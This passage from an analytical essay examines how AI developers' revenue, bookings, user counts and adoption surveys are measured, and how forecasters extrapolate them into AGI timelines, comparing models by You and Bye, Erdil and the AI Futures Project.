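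The press accounts compared in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, disagree about who produced the number. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, while Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. A source told CNN that it didn't come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who estimated it after Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September.

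The Information's version suggests another possible origin for the $70 billion figure. Reports in August had put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion. An investor who took $40 billion as the starting point for the quarter and added 70 percent would have arrived at $68 billion, almost $70 billion, without adjusting for partner sales. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the $70 billion was a mistake, and OpenAI's revenue as calculated by Anthropic's method remains unknown.

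The lower figure fits OpenAI's reported revenue much better. If the run rate grew steadily by 70 percent over the third quarter and ended at $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion and averaged about $39 billion. Revenue for the quarter would have been a little under $10 billion, close to the figure of about $10 billion that OpenAI gave investors. The same calculation with $70 billion gives more than $13 billion. This rules out $70 billion as a run rate on OpenAI's own accounting, though a grossed-up figure could still be that high.

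Another problem is that the August figure of $40 billion included revenue that OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Dina reports that OpenAI stopped receiving this money around April, when the two companies changed their agreement. The August figure therefore somewhat overstated what OpenAI was earning at the time, and the two published figures understate growth between August and September.

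The choice of method greatly affects comparisons between the companies. At the end of September, Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion and OpenAI's about $50 billion, a lead of 42 percent. If partner sales were still half of Anthropic's revenue, deducting the partners' 16 percent share of those sales would cut its figure to about $65 billion and its lead to about 31 percent. But if OpenAI's grossed-up figure really was $70 billion, it was almost level with Anthropic's $71 billion.

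These corrections should give similar results, but they don't. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's reported revenue excludes all sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, as KSL describes it, rather than just the partners' commissions. Another is that the $70 billion figure was wrong. Without a breakdown from OpenAI, the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain, and forecasters shouldn't give it much weight.

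This matters less for the argument about timelines, which depends mainly on growth. A method that always overstates revenue by 20 percent raises the whole curve on a log scale but leaves its slope unchanged. If revenue triples every year, even a 40 percent error moves the date at which revenue reaches a given level by less than four months. A change of method partway along the curve is a more serious problem because it can look like growth. Someone who plotted $40 billion for August and $70 billion for September would have concluded that OpenAI was growing by 75 percent in about six weeks.

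### Double counting across the industry

Adding up the revenue of many AI companies can also count the same money more than once, because some of them sell applications built on another company's model. If a lawyer pays $100 for a contract-review tool and its maker spends $60 of that on tokens from Anthropic, the maker reports $100 of revenue and Anthropic reports $60. The total is $160, though the only customer outside the industry spent $100. If Anthropic then pays a cloud company $30 for computing and the total includes cloud revenue, it rises to $190.

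An analyst can avoid this double counting by subtracting what each company buys from the others from its revenue, as in GDP, or by counting only what final customers pay. Both methods give $100 in the example, provided the $100 covers everything the companies charge.

The newsletter Exponential View removes this double counting from its industry-wide estimate, which was about $175 billion in June 2026. This kind of estimate is more useful than a simple sum for judging how much the rest of the economy spends on AI. It is harder to produce because application companies are mostly private, and outsiders usually have to guess how much revenue these companies pass on to model developers.

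The combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoids the problem because it excludes the application companies, so the $60 for tokens is counted only once. But it adds Anthropic's gross figure to an OpenAI figure that is at least partly net, so the total doesn't exactly measure either what customers pay or what the developers keep.

### Bookings and contracted revenue

A booking is the value of a signed customer contract. If a firm agrees to buy $500 million of computing over five years, the supplier has $500 million in bookings on the day of signing but has not yet earned any revenue. It recognizes about $100 million of revenue a year as it delivers the service. The value of the service it has not yet delivered is its remaining performance obligation, which cloud companies often call their backlog. After two years, the backlog from this contract is about $300 million.

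Bookings can grow far faster than sales. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that its commercial backlog had more than doubled in a year, to $625 billion, and that about 45 percent of it came from OpenAI. That share reflects a single AI developer's promise to buy computing rather than demand from ordinary businesses.

Anthropic has made such promises as a buyer. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to EconoTimes, nearly all of it for computing and supporting infrastructure. That is about eleven years of Anthropic's revenue at October's run rate. Only $70.7 billion, or 8 percent, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

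Suppliers add these commitments to their own figures when they sign the contracts. For example, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business was about $121.3 billion in early November, according to Rijo, up from the $114.5 billion disclosed a week earlier. A gain of nearly $7 billion in a week would look enormous on a revenue chart, but Google could take years to deliver the service.

Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less, which makes them firmer than statements of intent. But Anthropic can meet commitments of this size only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it. The backlog therefore shows that Anthropic and its suppliers are confident enough in that growth to sign contracts that depend on it. A forecaster who cites Anthropic's revenue, Google's backlog and Microsoft's backlog as three separate signs of demand is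 largely counting the same expectation several times.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a company that then buys the supplier's products. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on that company's computing services, the cloud company gains $10 billion of revenue and a stake in the developer, even though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything.

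Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that some of that money comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to know how much of that demand would exist without the investment. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent to $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Amazon doesn't disclose how much came from Anthropic. Google's cloud business grew 103 percent.

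Rising valuations can also make an investor's profits look better. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Rijo notes that Amazon made more from this investment in one quarter than it earned from advertising. The gain reflects what investors thought Anthropic was worth, so it isn't further evidence that customers were buying AI.

All this distorts the suppliers' figures much more than Anthropic's own. Amazon's investment in Anthropic doesn't count as Anthropic's revenue. It would add to revenue only if Amazon also bought Claude for its own use or gave its customers money to buy it. Since no customer accounts for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, Amazon's and Google's purchases for their own use make up at most a fifth of it, and possibly far less.

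A looser kind of circularity is harder to rule out. Many start-ups buy tokens with venture capital, and some sell their products below cost to attract users. Their spending shows that investors expect AI products to pay off, which is weaker evidence than a firm buying tokens out of its own profits. Anthropic's accounts don't separate the two kinds of customer.

The two developers differ in how much they rely on investors' money to pay for computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen, and earned $16.3 billion from customers. At the end of June it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly as much as it had raised in total. Customer revenue by then covered its computing bill, so only a small part of the funding could have gone back to the suppliers who provided some of it. That could change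 quickly as the larger commitments fall due.

OpenAI relies much more on investors. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, on revenue of about $10 billion. Some of that loss may be non-cash costs such as shares given to employees, but OpenAI clearly can't pay all its suppliers from sales. So when a cloud company reports growth because OpenAI is buying more computing, that growth partly reflects how much investors are willing to put into OpenAI.

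## How many people and firms use AI, and how heavily

Since 2025, AI revenue has grown mainly because spending per customer has risen. The number of people and firms using AI is still growing, but far more slowly than revenue, and a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the spending.

### Users of chat assistants

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, up from 100 million in 2023, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). CTV News puts the number at 900 million for late February 2026.

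OpenAI's later totals sometimes count users of all its products together. The more than one billion active users it announced in July 2026 included everyone its models reached, including users of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, also across all products. But on November 2 the head of its consumer products, Adam Fry, gave the same figure for ChatGPT alone, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The other products therefore seem to add too few people to change the rounded total, probably because most of their users also use ChatGPT.

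ChatGPT's weekly users grew nearly threefold a year between 2023 and October 2025, then by only about half over the next thirteen months, to 1.2 billion. Some slowdown was inevitable, since that is about one in seven people worldwide.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, counts users by the month. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's assistant, Gemini, passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. A monthly count includes people who use a product too rarely to appear in most weekly counts. For example, if 100 people open an app every week and another 100 open it on one random day a month, the app has 200 monthly users but about 123 in a given week.

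A product's monthly user count is at least as large as its weekly count, so ChatGPT has at least 1.2 billion monthly users, more than Gemini. The size of its lead is unknown because Gemini's weekly count could be anywhere below a billion. Growth rates are easier to compare, provided each company keeps using the same definition, and both products grew by roughly half in a year.

### Comparison with the personal computer and the internet

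Economists survey people to measure what share of a population uses AI, which company totals don't show. For one detailed US series, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. They ask employed people whether they use it for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and count anyone who answers yes to either as a user. They weight the answers to match the US population.

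*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows that the share of users rose almost linearly from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, by about 2.5 percentage points a quarter. The latest survey, from August 2026, found 60.8 percent, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. This one-point drop doesn't show that adoption has peaked, because it is well within the margin of error for a sample the size of the first survey's, which had 4,682 respondents.

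Adoption grew much more slowly than sales. The share of American adults using AI rose by less than 40 percent in those seven quarters, while the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about sixteenfold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Some of the new revenue came from abroad, but new users can't explain most of it.

Bick and his colleagues also compared AI with two earlier technologies. They started the clock at each one's first mass-market product, which for the personal computer (PC) was the IBM PC of 1981 and for generative AI was ChatGPT. Their PC figures come from a government survey that first asked about computers in 1984, so they can't see the first three years. By then about 20 percent of adults used a PC. The internet also stood at about 20 percent after two years, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), while generative AI was at nearly 40 percent after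 less than two. (That was the figure first published for August 2024; the current series puts it at 44.6 percent.)

The comparison makes AI's adoption look more impressive than it was, because a PC in the early 1980s was a major purchase and ChatGPT is a free website. Almost everyone in the survey already had a phone or a computer and could try it within a minute. AI therefore started fast partly because the two technologies it is being compared with had already slowly spread. Using a PC also took more commitment. Few people bought one to use it once a week, whereas asking ChatGPT a single question can make someone a user.

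AI's early lead over PCs almost disappears at work, where the comparison is fairer because employers pay for the equipment. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that about 28 percent of workers used AI for their jobs in August 2024, close to the 25 percent who used PCs in 1984. AI has pulled ahead since then. By the Harvard tracker's comparison, it has now reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. The tracker also gives a lower figure of 40.5 percent for August 2026, compared with 45 percent in May. That difference looks too large for sampling error, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

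### Why surveys of firms disagree

Estimates of how many firms use AI run from about a fifth to almost all of them. The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the survey's results. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the European equivalent, an annual survey across 32 countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the two surveys.

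Other estimates come from private data or surveys of managers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, estimates adoption from its customers' payments. Its economist publishes the results each month, most recently in Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's estimate with those of Ramp and the Census Bureau.

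| Source and date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, about early 2025 | EU firms with at least ten employees that use any of eight AI technologies | roughly 20% |
| Census Bureau, to November 1, 2026 | US firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, October 2026 | Ramp's US customers that paid for AI during the month | 57% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to their executives | 69% |
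| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% |

The Eurostat figure is approximate. The St. Louis Fed reports that about 4 percent of firms use AI in production and that use for any purpose is, on average, about five times as common.

The wording of the question explains part of the spread. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could honestly answer no. In November the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share answering yes rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, which the old US question missed, and only 21 percent use it in production.

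The old survey question misled researchers by putting adoption at 5 to 7 percent of US firms when surveys of workers were finding 35 to 40 percent. Several early papers cited the low figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among businesses. The St. Louis Fed's economists think the gap was mostly an illusion, but their correction doesn't close it. If American firms followed the European pattern, the old 10 percent would have become about 45 percent under the broader question, not 17. One possible reason for the difference is that Europe's survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind managers of uses they would otherwise forget.

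In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, to comply with an executive order. The form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The change seems to have had little effect on the results. The share was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old term and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

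Surveys also disagree because some count firms and others count workers. For example, a town might have ten shops that employ ten people each and one factory that employs 400. If only the factory uses AI, and only a quarter of its staff use it, then 9 percent of the town's firms use AI, 80 percent of its workers have an employer that uses AI, and 20 percent of its workers use it themselves.

The American figures for late 2025 follow the same pattern. According to TechInformed, a Federal Reserve staff note (2026) comparing three surveys found that 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted it. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison calculates from the Census data that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it in October 2026, compared with about 21 percent of those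 with five to nine.

Firm size explains only part of the gap. When Census researchers weighted their survey by employment, the share rose from 18 percent to only 32 percent, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. That is still far below the 78 percent from a survey of executives. The Federal Reserve suggests that respondents may also disagree about how much use is enough to count, that managers may not know what employees do, and that some people may say yes because it sounds modern.

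The private samples are also unrepresentative. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 businesses, but all of them chose to buy Ramp's services. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. The same article acknowledges that Ramp's method also misses some users because it can't detect free tools or AI features inside other software.

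The best evidence of how fast adoption is growing is a survey series that asks the same people the same question. The Census figure rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent in less than eleven months under the question's second wording. Short stretches of such a series can still mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart from the same survey that appeared to show adoption among large companies falling from about 14 percent to 12 percent. The share of large companies using AI, as measured by the broader question, later rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to around 40 percent in October.

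### How heavily people use AI

Adoption rates count a firm as an adopter whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. Measures of how heavily firms use AI show much more modest uptake.

Working time is perhaps the most useful of these measures. American workers spent 5.3 percent of their working hours, or about two hours of a 40-hour week, using generative AI in August 2026, according to the Harvard tracker. Since only 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs, the average user spent about five hours a week using it. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it less, averaging 1.5 hours a week.

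Bick, Blandin and Deming have also measured which tasks people use AI for. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a US government database, and asked which the worker performed and which AI regularly helped with. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarizes the answers of nearly 14,000 workers. The economists call AI use widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate of at least 50 percent among the people who perform them, and no task has a rate above 70 percent.

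AI use is shallow partly because the technology can't do tasks like driving a truck or drawing blood. But only 17 percent of medical secretaries use AI, compared with a standard prediction of 61 percent based on their tasks. The economists think privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes hold back use in such jobs. People who do nearly identical work also differ greatly in how much they use AI, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. AI could already help with more of the work in many jobs, so use could grow for years without better models.

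AI developers also study usage through their own chat logs, as Anthropic does for its Economic Index and OpenAI does for its studies of ChatGPT. These logs record what people typed rather than what they remember, but they measure chats rather than workers, so one heavy user can outweigh many light ones. They also usually omit the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper behind the task survey, find that methods based on chat logs tend to sort too many conversations into generic activities that could belong to many jobs.

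Most people who use AI don't pay for it. ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. That is about one weekly user in twelve. In February 2026, it had over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, or about one weekly user in fifteen. The number of paying users grew by roughly 70 percent in those ten months, about twice as fast as the number of weekly users.

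Use through the API, which comes mostly from other companies' software rather than people typing questions, has grown even faster. According to Altman, it rose from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to 6 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 15 billion by the spring of 2026. API traffic therefore grew thirtyfold in the first period, when weekly users grew eightfold, and two and a half times in the second, when weekly users grew by about an eighth. However, a token isn't a fixed amount of useful work, and newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question.

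### Coding agents and the heaviest spenders

Software developers are among the heaviest users. About 80 percent of computer programmers use AI at work, according to the St. Louis Fed, although this includes those who only ask a chat assistant for help. Far fewer people used coding agents in early 2026, even though these agents were already driving Anthropic's growth. OpenAI reported that its coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users in February, more than triple the number at the start of the year, and it passed 2 million soon afterwards. ChatGPT had more than 400 times as many weekly users.

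Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from it, and says that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The top 1 percent of Ramp's customers by AI spending paid a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm paid $16.32, less than the price of one basic subscription. Engineering departments accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026.

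This concentration makes it hard to predict how far spending can grow. If the typical firm eventually spends even a tenth of what the top 1 percent spend now, AI revenue has a lot of room to grow. But the top firms may be unusual because they produce software, which AI is good at, and the typical firm may never have a reason to spend that much. Kharazian finds that spending by ordinary firms is growing slowly. Customer support may be an exception, since its share of spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, though Kharazian expects support departments to rely on cheaper models.

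Anthropic's run rate jumped 14 percent in October, but spending on its tokens among Ramp's customers grew by only 0.5 percent that month. The jump therefore seems to have come mainly from buyers outside Ramp's sample, perhaps a few very large companies or many firms abroad.

Businesses use far fewer AI tokens on weekends than on weekdays, and ordinary spending on company cards falls in the same way. Stevens and Kharazian (2026) argue in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that if agents worked around the clock without human direction, businesses would use nearly as many tokens on weekends as on weekdays. The weekend drop is good evidence that people still start most of the work. It is weaker evidence about how much they delegate, because a programmer who gives an agent a four-hour task every weekday morning would produce the same pattern.

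### The dispute over the speed of diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that AI will change the economy slowly. They separate progress in AI models from the development of useful products, the decision to use them, and the reorganization of work around them. They argue that the pace of the later steps depends on how quickly people and institutions change, however fast the models improve. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

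Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that AI is spreading unusually fast. They point out that 40 percent of American adults used it in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours, and that the comparison with PCs doesn't account for the price of a PC or the hours people spent using one.

Two more years of data support the claim that AI use is still shallow. Workers use AI for 5.3 percent of work hours, which is only moderately above the top of the 2024 range. But the data are evidence against the idea that institutions will take decades even to begin adopting AI. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, a quarter of American firms report using AI, including about two fifths of the large ones. With electricity, the slow part was reorganizing after adoption, and none of these surveys directly measures whether firms are reorganizing around AI.

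One reply is that heavy use comes some time after wide adoption. Economists at the St. Louis Fed find that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and the economists expect use to deepen as more workers gain experience. That expectation may be too optimistic, since early adopters were probably keener to begin with, and later adopters may never use AI as much.

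Defenders of short timelines can also argue that the average firm is a poor guide to how fast AI could change the economy. A start-up that spends $10,000 a month per employee on AI has no existing operations to reorganize. If such firms can outcompete established ones, the economy could change faster than established firms do. So far, though, these firms are concentrated in software and finance, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much slower change in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulation is strict.

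The dispute matters less for forecasts in which AI first speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone requires adoption by only one leading AI company, which has every reason to use its own product and doesn't need anyone's permission. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would hardly delay that milestone, but it could delay transformative AI by years, because transformative AI depends on changes across the whole economy. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still expect AGI soon.

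User counts are also a poor guide to AGI because they don't measure what the product can do. A better model may bring in no new users if most people who want a chat assistant already have one, and a cheaper or better advertised model may bring in millions without being more capable. ChatGPT's user growth slowed from nearly threefold a year to about one and a half times while coding agents became good enough to multiply Anthropic's revenue. A forecaster tracking capability by user counts would have concluded that progress was slowing.

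## Calculating a date from a revenue curve

To turn revenue into a timeline, a forecaster chooses a level of revenue that would indicate transformative AI and works out when the curve reaches it. If revenue is R₀ today and multiplies by g every year, it reaches a threshold T after t years, where R₀ × gᵗ = T. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(T / R₀) / ln g

Current revenue is the easiest input to find. Forecasters have to guess the threshold, and the growth multiple depends heavily on which months they measure.

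For example, Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Suppose the threshold is $10 trillion, about 8 percent of gross world product. Revenue would have to grow 125-fold, and ln 125 is 4.83. If revenue grows tenfold a year, ln g is 2.30 and revenue reaches the threshold in 2.1 years, in December 2028. If revenue triples each year, it reaches the threshold in 4.4 years, in spring 2031. The table shows the results for other growth multiples and for thresholds ten times lower and higher.

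| Growth multiple per year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 11.9 | 17.6 |

Raising the revenue threshold tenfold delays the calculated date by one year if revenue grows tenfold annually, but by almost six years if it grows 50% a year. The threshold therefore matters little to someone who expects very fast growth. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since nobody knows the right threshold, but it also means that the date depends almost entirely on the growth multiple.

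The formula assumes that revenue grows by the same multiple every year. You and Bye describe a more usual path for a maturing industry, in which annual growth falls from threefold to twofold, then to 50 percent, and then to the 20 to 30 percent typical of today's technology giants. If Anthropic spent one year at each of the first three rates and then grew 25 percent a year, its revenue would take nearly 15 years to reach $10 trillion, compared with 4.4 years if it kept tripling. Revenue triples in the first year on both paths, so we couldn't tell from another year of threefold growth which path Anthropic was on.

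### Measuring the growth rate

Anthropic's figures support several very different annual growth multiples. To annualize quarterly growth, a forecaster raises the growth factor to the fourth power. Revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which gives an annual multiple of about 4.6 (1.467⁴). The run rate rose 23 percent in three months, from $65 billion at the end of July to $80 billion at the end of October, which gives only about 2.3 (1.23⁴).

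| Measure of Anthropic's growth | Annual multiple | Date revenue reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, compared with a year earlier | 12.3 | October 2028 |
| Run rate, end of September to end of October | 4.9 | November 2029 |
| Third-quarter revenue, compared with the second quarter | 4.6 | end of 2029 |
| Run rate, end of July to end of October | 2.3 | August 2032 |

The two three-month measures disagree because they cover different months. Comparing one quarter's total with the next in effect compares the middle of May with the middle of August. That period includes most of the rise from $47 billion to $65 billion. The run-rate comparison begins at the end of July, when that rise was already over. The run-rate measure is therefore a better guide to recent growth, though it uses only two figures. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion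 pre-IPO* (2026) takes the first from a Bloomberg report, and the second is an estimate.

Annualizing also magnifies errors. If a three-month growth factor is 5 percent too high, the annual multiple is 22 percent too high, and the same error in a one-month factor makes it 80 percent too high. Even a rounding difference can change the result. Using the $81 billion in Anthropic's filing, as Ehsan reports it, instead of Sacra's $80 billion makes the last date in the table about four months earlier.

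Comparing revenue with a year earlier avoids most of this noise, but it includes the very fast growth of early 2026, which has since slowed. An annual growth multiple between 2.3 and 4.9 seems a fair estimate for late 2026. Anthropic's revenue would then reach $10 trillion between late 2029 and the summer of 2032, if growth slowed no further.

### Extrapolations that assume constant growth

The boldest version of the argument, a forecast from early 2026, uses only Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years to roughly $10 billion. The forecaster guessed that the leading AI company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. If tenfold growth continued, Anthropic would reach the bottom of that range at the end of 2026 and the top at the end of 2028. AGI here means AI so useful that losing it would slow AI research more than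 losing the human researchers would.

A hundredfold range of thresholds produces only a two-year range of dates because the assumed growth is so fast. Crossing the same range would take more than four years if revenue tripled each year, and nearly seven if it doubled. The forecaster considered the growth assumption dubious and expected revenue growth to slow at some point, but could also imagine the trend continuing until AGI.

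Anthropic may well enter the range on schedule. It needs to grow by 23 percent in the last two months of 2026 to reach $100 billion, and two more months like October would be enough. Reaching $100 billion would support the growth assumption, but it would be little evidence on whether that figure is anywhere near the right threshold.

Another calculation, from 2025, estimates when AI would account for a fifth of US GDP, or about $6 trillion. It starts with $20 billion of AI company revenue, half of it American, and assumes that revenue triples each year. It also assumes that AI adds ten dollars to GDP for every dollar the companies collect, since customers keep most of the benefit. American revenue would therefore have to reach $600 billion, a 60-fold increase. That would take ln 60 / ln 3, or 3.7 years, which gives a date in the first half of 2029.

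The factor of ten is a guess. If AI added only three dollars to GDP per dollar of revenue, the date would be about a year later. The forecaster gave about a 35 percent chance that revenue would grow at least this fast all the way to the threshold before 2030, and thought the calculation showed only that very short timelines were plausible.

The simplest estimate is You and Bye's six years, which comes from tripling the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic every year until it equals the world economy. They don't treat it as a forecast and use it mainly to put each new year of growth in context. On the same trend, the leading developers' revenue would match that of the largest technology companies in one or two years, and in less than four it would equal the amount the world economy now adds each year. These nearer milestones are more useful than the final date because a forecaster can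 check them in time to revise the forecast.

### Erdil's case for a slowdown

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, starts from a similar point but reaches a much later date for when AI will be able to do all remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. Wages make up about 60 percent of US GDP, and remote jobs account for 46 percent of those wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have a smaller share of remote jobs.

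Erdil then extrapolates the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, to that $20 trillion threshold. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025. If it doubled about once a year, it would reach the threshold in seven to eight years.

Erdil doesn't believe this date either, because very fast growth usually slows as companies get larger. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Nvidia's growth already seemed to be slowing. Since early 2023, it had added about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic.

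Erdil's forecast lies between constant exponential growth, where the growth rate stays the same after every doubling, and linear growth, where it halves. Erdil expects the rate to fall by about 30 percent, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes more than eight, and all seven take about 26 years. This simplifies Erdil's curve, but the result is not far from Erdil's median of about 20 years. Erdil gives about a 30 percent chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years.

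Erdil's forecast of several decades depends on a substantial slowdown in growth, although Erdil argues that the exact figure of 30 percent hardly matters because allowing for any slowdown would lead to a similar forecast. If the growth rate fell by 10 percent per doubling, seven doublings would take about ten years, and if it fell by 20 percent, about fifteen. The internet boom and two years of Nvidia's accounts are not enough evidence to estimate the size of the slowdown precisely.

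A reply to Erdil keeps the $20 trillion figure for remote work but replaces Nvidia's revenue with that of the AI developers, which was $20 billion and tripling each year. This change alone shortens the constant-growth forecast from about 7.3 years to 6.3. The reply also assumes that developers would collect only a tenth of the value of the work, so they would need revenue of $2 trillion. That shortens the forecast to 4.2 years, which puts the date in the second half of 2029.

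These changes account for about three years of the disagreement, while Erdil's slowdown adds more than a decade. The forecaster who replied also thought a slowdown was more likely than not, and gave only about a 30 percent chance that revenue would keep up this pace until it reached $2 trillion. The two disagree mainly about how soon and how sharply growth will slow.

They also disagree about what might speed growth up again. Many people with short timelines expect AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting progress to raise revenue elsewhere. Erdil thinks research also needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, so growth would accelerate only after AI had automated much of the economy. That would be too late to bring forward the date when AI automates remote work.

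### The AI Futures Project's revenue model

The AI Futures Project has come to rely more on revenue, though it no longer uses the simple formula. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) mentioned revenue extrapolation mainly as an alternative to its own method. It calculated that frontier AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1 times a year, would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031 if that growth continued.

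The group gave this date some weight but put more trust in its main model, which extrapolated time horizons (the length of the tasks that AI can complete) rather than revenue. The group pointed out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off, although AI might be an exception because it could in principle do everything. It also said that revenue trends often change, so a forecaster should model what drives them, and that nobody knew what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

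By April 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI to advance faster. Its *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group added two more ways to estimate how capable an AI must be to reach this milestone, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed up the company's software engineers at all, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of about 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19:

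5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

This calculation gives May 2028. Its estimate of present uplift, 2, is very uncertain, since a study by the evaluator METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by about a year.

The revenue method begins with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project assumes that ECI rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In August 2026, the project estimated that the frontier was at 161 points and rising by 15 points a year.

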